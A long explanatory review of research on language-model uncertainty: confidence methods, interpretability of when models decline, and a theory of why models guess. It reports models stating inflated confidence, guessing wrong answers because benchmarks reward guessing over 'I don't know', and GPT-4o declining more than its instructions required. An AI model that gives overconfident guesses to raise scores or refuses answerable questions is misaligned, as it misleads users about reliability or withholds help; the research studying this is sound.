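The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it, and researchers call the stated figure verbalized confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, and found the figures reasonably well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues showed that chatbots could do something similar without special training. For models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities.

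Tian and colleagues' two-step version is still in use. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives a form in which the prompt repeats the question and the model's answer, labelled "your guess", and asks only for the probability that the guess is correct. This takes one extra short query. A user can also ask for the answer and the confidence together, which adds only a few tokens. Both methods work with any chatbot.

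A language model's stated confidence is itself generated text, so habits in the training data can influence it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, as people often do. These values are too high when the questions are hard, and there are so few of them that many right and wrong answers receive the same value.

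Token probabilities can break some of these ties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that has the model begin its confidence with "0." and then reads the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The extra 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. Suppose that for one answer the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 70%, 8 a probability of 20% and 5 a probability of 10%. The confidence is then 0.89. If the probabilities for another answer are 40%, 30% and 30%, the confidence is 0.80. The most likely text is "0.9" in both cases, so someone reading only the text could not see the difference in confidence.

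### Which signal is best calibrated

Most of these methods date from before reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of newer models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models with publicly available parameters. The questions covered science and maths, from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems whose answers are hard to look up.

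Their first test measured the probability of the answer's letter on multiple-choice questions, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. After post-training, many models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether they were right or wrong. This was worse than ordinary overconfidence because temperature scaling, which had restored calibration in the models of 2022, cannot help once the scores for right and wrong answers no longer differ.

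Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their working, and their final probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 considered several options at greater length, and their probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of models without post-training, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this but could not test it. The collapse is to be expected because the probability of the final letter depends on all the text before it. If the working ends with "so option B is correct", the letter B is almost certain to follow, even if the working contains a mistake.

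In a second test, the models wrote full solutions, and Müller and colleagues calculated a confidence in four ways. P(True) was close to 100% for many models whatever the quality of the answer, because it relies on the same collapsed token probabilities. Multiplying together a confidence for each token gave scores that fell towards zero on every long answer. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values. It showed no relation to accuracy in models without reasoning training and was somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions.

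Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. The program collected ten solutions to each problem, extracted the final answer from each, and used the share that agreed as the confidence. Answers varied more on harder problems, which lowered the confidence. Matching answers were easy to identify because each was a number or a listed option. Comparing free-text answers would require the less reliable judgements of meaning that semantic entropy uses. Generating ten full solutions per question also takes many tokens, as the reasoning models averaged over 4,000 per solution on GPQA.

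### Which signal ranks answers best

A system that only has to decide which answers to withhold needs discrimination more than calibration. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement on this measure. They used three mid-sized reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) and 17 sets of questions. When they took several samples, they kept the most common answer and averaged the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. They also tried a combined score, the plain average of the agreement and the stated confidence. These are the AUROCs:

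| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A single stated confidence did as well as agreement between two samples in mathematics and better in the other subjects. Combining the two signals worked best, and the combination with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. Agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, so it leaves many ties that the stated confidence can break. The weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was zero. Asking for the confidence in a more elaborate way, for example by telling the model to check its working first, did not help much.

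There were exceptions. On law questions, agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with only 0.57 for stated confidence. On problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, agreement had an AUROC of 0.83 and stated confidence 0.66, but there were only 60 problems and the margins of error are wide.

These results seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who advise against relying on stated confidence. Part of the explanation is that a model's stated confidence can rank its answers usefully even when every figure is too high. The choice of models probably matters too, because Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models, for which Müller and colleagues also found stated confidence more informative. For a reasoning model, two samples and a stated confidence are a good basis for deciding which answers to withhold, and they take about twice the computation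 of answering once. If the user needs an accurate percentage, the evidence favours measuring agreement across more samples.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested token probabilities, which Del and colleagues did not, in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence worse at ranking them, whether the reasoning came from the prompt or from training. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and with short working, using the same total computation. With long working, agreement between samples was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence still did this well. During long working, the model may already have rejected alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as disagreement between samples.

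### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or report can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, and a single confidence score for the whole text does not show which ones to check. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage, and split the text into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, asked GPT-4 each question three times, and averaged the semantic entropy of the answers. They asked questions instead of regenerating each sentence because a new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their career. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took about 20 extra queries per claim.

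Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared methods that need less computation in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write biographies and short texts on science and geography. The simplest method generates ten more responses to the same prompt. For each claim in the original response, a small program estimates the probability that each new response supports it, then averages the ten probabilities. Another method draws a network that links claims to the responses supporting them, and scores each claim by how central it is. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each method. The computation figures are calculated from the paper's formulas for a response with 25 claims, which is about the average.

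| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra queries | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check claims against ten other responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Network of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | about 750 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |

The simplest method scored within 0.01 of the network, and five extra responses were nearly as useful as ten. Stated confidence ranked between these two methods and the questions. Token probabilities, which Bouchard and colleagues tested only on whole responses, gave mixed results. Their correlation with the share of correct claims in each biography was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models.

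The question method did badly partly because the claims were so small. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so varied replies do not indicate an error. A more specific question, "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had worked with larger pieces of text, which may explain their better results.

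In the simplest method, a claim can also score low just because the other responses don't mention it. When Bouchard and colleagues adjusted the score to ignore responses that neither supported nor contradicted the claim, it became worse at separating true claims from false ones, apparently because facts come up more regularly than inventions. However, the scores were not accurate as percentages, and their expected calibration error was rarely below 0.1.

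Bouchard and colleagues used a language model to check facts against Wikipedia, which introduces some errors. Amit and colleagues avoided this by setting tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), so they could mark every number automatically. Confidence often failed to separate right numbers from wrong ones, even when it distinguished better rows from worse ones. They also warn that a high AUROC over a whole test can be misleading, because a model can raise its score by being more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't show which numbers in a single answer are wrong.

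Even an imperfect ranking of claims by confidence can make a text more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked half of the claims from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. A language model can then rewrite the remaining claims as continuous text. This edited version has fewer errors but gives the reader no sign that the model was unsure, so Bouchard and colleagues' software also returns the original response and every claim's confidence score.

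## What happens inside a model when it answers or declines

The methods described so far assess a model by the text it writes and the probabilities it gives. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine the calculations that lead to a reply, and change them to see whether the reply changes.

### Finding a feature and turning it up or down

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaMA-3-8B. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, such as a name in the question, and small networks called MLP sublayers process each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

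The simplest way to read these numbers is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Researchers therefore also look for features, patterns in the numbers that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of basketball. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the list x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

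x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a pattern, each a measures how active that pattern is, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the number of active patterns, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers then label a pattern by reading the passages where it is most active.

Researchers can turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its pattern to the list of numbers a model computes as it runs, or turn it down by subtracting one. This is called steering. If turning up a feature labelled "unknown name" makes a model decline questions it would normally answer, while adding random patterns of similar size does not, the feature probably helps cause the model to decline.

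### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features for the MLP sublayers, and used it to trace which features influenced a particular word of a reply. Because the replacement only approximates the original model, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original.

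When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. These are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

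This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their own group, none of those features was active and the model declined. They then changed the features in each case:

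| Question | Normal reply | Change | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Known-answer features up | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Known-answer features down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Unfamiliar-name features up | Still does not decline |
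| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Known-answer features up | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Another group's paper | Known-answer features down | Declines |

Most of these results fit the hypothesis, but the third does not, and many of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, a person needs a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. The examples therefore show that the mechanism exists in this model, but not how many of the model's hallucinations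 it causes.

### Known and unknown names in smaller models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using many more names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between.

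"Do I Know This Entity?" used sparse autoencoders to find one feature that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown ones, across players, films, cities and songs. The second was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and the altered film and song titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These features appeared mainly in the middle layers.

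Ferrando and colleagues then asked the assistant version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally declined some of them. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all, and removing its ability to produce that feature made it decline far fewer. Turning up the known-name feature only slightly reduced how often it declined. The effects were weaker in the larger model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the version of Gemma without post-training, so post-training probably taught the assistant to use a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

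The unknown-name feature also affected how Gemma looks up facts. Certain attention heads in its later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Turning up the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

A name can be familiar to a model that lacks the particular fact, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicted errors when the model answered rather than declined. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best such feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences about missing information, such as one reporting that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

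### Whether confidence drives the decision

A name feature is the same for every question about a person, but confidence should vary from one answer to the next. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether models use this kind of confidence when they decline. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the questions when it had the option.

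The experiment had four phases. In the first, the models had to choose one of four answers, and Kumaran and colleagues recorded two kinds of confidence. One was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The other was verbalized confidence, for which they showed the model its own answer and had it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, they repeated the questions with declining as a fifth option. In the third, they steered Gemma's internal confidence up or down. In the fourth, they told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold.

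In the second phase, GPT-4o's earlier probability was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than the question's difficulty or wording. At a confidence of 77%, the model was about equally likely to answer or decline. But its decisions were not very good. When it had to answer, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the error penalty L is above about 1.5. The instructions encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

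To steer Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues recorded its internal numbers on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly favoured its answer over declining and 25 where it did so weakly. They averaged the numbers for each group, then used the difference between the averages as a pattern to add to Gemma's internal numbers or subtract from them. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined 28% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59% with low-confidence steering to 54% with high-confidence steering.

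This is good evidence that something inside Gemma controls whether it declines, but it is less clear whether that is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues built the pattern from the gap between the best answer and the option to decline, so it may partly represent a tendency to decline. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to probability shifting from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. However, Gemma always chose the most probable option, so shifting probability to the real answers is almost the same as making it decline less often.

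The fourth phase showed that instructions also affect when models decline. GPT-4o declined more often as the stated confidence threshold rose, but it was more cautious than the instructions required. When it was 80% confident in its answer, it declined about half the time at a stated threshold of 46%. Gemma rarely declined until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the instructions.

In all four models, verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability did. Yet it helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for the probability. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model combines the strength of its preferred answer with a separate evaluation of that answer. If so, whether a model declines depends partly on a signal that predicts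 its errors relatively poorly.

They also trained probes on Gemma's internal activations just before it answered. The probes predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the probability itself. They found no unused information in Gemma about which answers were right.

### Answering despite a warning signal

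Questions that nobody could answer give a different result. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their questions came in equal parts from a collection that includes questions with no definite answer, a set of multi-step questions, some of which lack a document needed for the answer, and SQuAD 2.0.

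For each question, they compared the raw score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know":

margin = best answering score − best declining score

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign matched whether the model then answered or declined. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions to decline. Even so, the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

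To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP sublayer an adjustable gate that could pass or block its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first under pressure to open and then under pressure to close. They call the components whose gates resisted the pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's components. The components they labelled as promoting an answer tended to be in earlier layers than those they labelled as promoting abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

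Amplifying either group up to threefold changed the models' decisions in the expected direction:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. Removing the answer-promoting group, however, made models switch from declining to answering far more often than the reverse, and made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Labels such as "answer-promoting" describe how a component's effect differs between the two kinds of question, so they are only a loose guide to what the component does on its own.

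Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control, in which the model has a warning signal but does not act on it. Their best evidence comes from a small network they trained to decide whether to answer, using only the outputs of the circuit's components. It decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32%. A similar network that used the same number of random components from outside the circuit did no better than the models. The circuit therefore contained enough information to correct about two fifths of the wrong decisions. For the rest, the signal may have been missing or too weak for this network to use.

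The experiment covers only whether a question has an answer, not whether a model's answer to an ordinary question is right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes models failing to use what they know on questions that do have answers. In each question, the model had to choose between two scientists, and separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled one out and the fact that fitted the other. One setting of Claude got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Those wrong choices made up 61% of its errors, while at most 5.5% of errors came from cases where a model knew neither fact. A signal that showed only whether the model knew the facts would have missed most of Claude's mistakes.

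### What the probes detect

The steering experiments show that internal signals affect whether particular models decline short questions. This is evidence that these models have some internal signal related to their own ignorance, but it does not show that they have self-knowledge in general. Ferrando and colleagues warn that recognising names may be specific to how models recall facts. As with P(IK), a signal may also predict errors only because it reflects which questions are hard for everyone.

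Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well they could predict from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. They used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to convert each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's internal state, but its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. It could succeed by learning, for example, that LLaMA did better in some subjects than in others, or that a model can often guess the answer to a question with two options.

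Seo and colleagues compared this classifier with a probe on LLaMA's internal state. They then repeated the comparison with test questions from subject areas that were not in the training data:

| Questions | Subject areas | Question text only | LLaMA's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | Same as in training | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel (short facts) | New | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain (long answers) | Same as in training | 0.69 | 0.85 |
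| Explain (long answers) | New | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Much of the probe's apparent success came from the question, and a good part of that success disappeared in new subject areas. The remaining advantage of 0.07 to 0.12 suggests that LLaMA's internal state contains some information about what this particular model knows. On short facts in new subject areas, though, the probe did slightly worse than a much simpler method, in which Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and used the probabilities for the first token of its answer. This method gave an AUROC of 0.73.

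Kadavath and colleagues found that models predicted their own results slightly better than each other's, but later comparisons found less evidence of such private knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on a broad multiple-choice test. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that probes on a model's own internal state had little or no advantage over probes on other models. Such comparisons are difficult partly because models often get the same questions right, which leaves few cases where private knowledge could make a difference.

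Even a signal specific to one model may show only that the model has stored something about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the wrong answers of LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model into two kinds. Some use a real association, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where Obama's political career began. Others are merely plausible, as when a model names a city of birth for someone it has no information about. To tell the two kinds apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

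The best probe on LLaMA had an AUROC of 0.93 when separating right answers from unsupported guesses, but only 0.69 when separating them from errors based on a real association. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 on the first task and 0.49, no better than chance, on the second. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page predicted about as well as the probability on both tasks. Claude's mistake about Karpathy also looks like an error of association, since Karpathy is closely linked with the field of the paper Claude named.

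Errors of association are more common for famous subjects. They made up almost 30% of LLaMA's wrong answers about the most-viewed subjects, but only about 1% for the least-viewed. They are also hard to remove by training. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unsupported guesses, while keeping its right answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it would otherwise have made an unsupported guess, but only 28% of those where it had made an error of association. It declined questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%.

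## Why language models guess

Nguyen and colleagues found that models often answer a question even when an internal signal indicates that the question has no answer. Kalai and colleagues trace much of this guessing to the way developers train and test models. They argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods likely even if every sentence in the training text is true. Developers then compare models using scores that reward a guess more than "I don't know".

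### Writing statements and judging them

Pretraining gives a model examples of text, but no labels that mark statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues relate pretraining to a labelled task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program has to classify each statement as valid or invalid. Half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible false statements. A program can easily spot a misspelled greeting because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a stranger's correct birthday from the wrong dates.

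Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 of the Nature paper links the errors a model writes to the mistakes this rule makes:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and the mislabelling rate is the share of the mixture that the rule labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold of 1/|E| occur in the model's writing and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

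Suppose the only possible statements each give a date as one person's birthday, so one is right and 364 are wrong. The model never saw the birthday in training, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every statement invalid. That is correct for the false half of the mixture and wrong for the true half, so the mislabelling rate is 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

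The proof deals separately with false statements above the threshold and valid statements below it. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. If it is above the threshold, the rule mislabels it and the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. Such statements therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the mislabelling rate.

Now suppose that valid statements below the threshold make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the mixture. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's writing also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the mislabelling rate.

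Pretraining tends to make δ small. The pretraining penalty is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the training text. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is how fast the penalty initially changes under this rescaling, so a model with a large δ could easily be improved.

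### Facts that appear only once

A second result estimates how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let N be the number of examples in the training data and s the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions.

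If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of a person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections to this minimum are larger when there is less data. With a δ of zero, they lower it to 18.9% for a billion statements and 7.7% for a million.

The errors come from people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A model could memorise the birthdays that appear only once, so it need not get those wrong. Their share of the data gives an estimate of how often new statements will concern people whose birthdays are missing. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements collected so far concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further statements will probably concern someone new.

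The training data contain no information about a missing birthday, so in the proof in their supplement, Kalai and colleagues treat the true date as if it were chosen at random after training. This does not change the model, which could not have learned a date before it was chosen.

A simple program that memorises every fact it sees and guesses at random about the rest could come close to this minimum, with an error rate near s. For each question, it also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the source text. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a model that imitates the text will still guess when the text would have contained an answer.

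The result isn't useful for capital cities, which appear so often that s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. It also can't explain invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, on web pages and CVs and in other papers' reference lists, yet models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

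Counting letters is another weakness of this kind. According to the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Why the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable

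Some of the assumptions are unrealistic but make the result cautious. One is that the training text is perfect. Real text contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat, so its error rate should be higher. Other assumptions limit what the result covers. The calculation for one-off facts assumes that each answer is random, independent of the others and worded in only one way. That suits birthdays, but a person's nationality is partly predictable from their name, so if 20% of nationalities were one-off facts, that would not imply a 20% error rate. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

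*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined truth only by the training source. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia, even a true one. Theorem 1 allows valid statements that are not in the source.

The term δ allows for a model that doesn't hallucinate. In the single-birthday example, if the source text always gives the date but the model always writes "I don't know", that reply is above the threshold and accounts for all of the model's output and none of the source text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the theorem then falls below zero, and the theorem no longer implies that the model makes any errors.

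The preprint describes a program that uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The program doesn't hallucinate, but its output is a poor imitation of ordinary text. The preprint therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Post-training can move a model away from imitating text.

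Kalai and colleagues use δ to compare a model's writing with its training source. They describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, and remark that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The remark does not count against calibrated confidence, which means that a model's confidence matches its results. A chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure can have a large δ and still report accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

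A model does not need to know much to decline questions it cannot answer. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how sure it is.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests give it no credit for doing so. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the penalty L is zero, and so is the confidence threshold for answering, L/(1 + L). Any answer that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

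If the right answer is on a finite list of plausible answers, at least one answer on the list has some chance of being right, because the answers' probabilities of being right must add up to at least 1. Guessing is therefore the best policy on every question, however unsure the model is.

A model that guesses on 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A model that declines to answer all of them will get none right and none wrong, but it will rank lower in a table of accuracy scores.

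Developers use test scores to choose training data, training methods and which version to release, so model habits that raise the scores tend to persist. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself may depend only on whether the final answer is right.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring was in ten benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields).

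The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one with a made-up answer.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, though they chose them for their influence. Other tests already treat abstention differently. For example, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses the net score, which subtracts a point for each error. The survey also shows that there is an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing that incentive causes.

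### Two models on the same questions

A less reliable model can score higher on accuracy, as happened on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* reported that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors.

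Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison themselves. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
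| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 1.6 points higher, so it had scored lower before because it declined to answer some questions, not because it knew less. Without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's net score was −5, compared with −56 for o4-mini.

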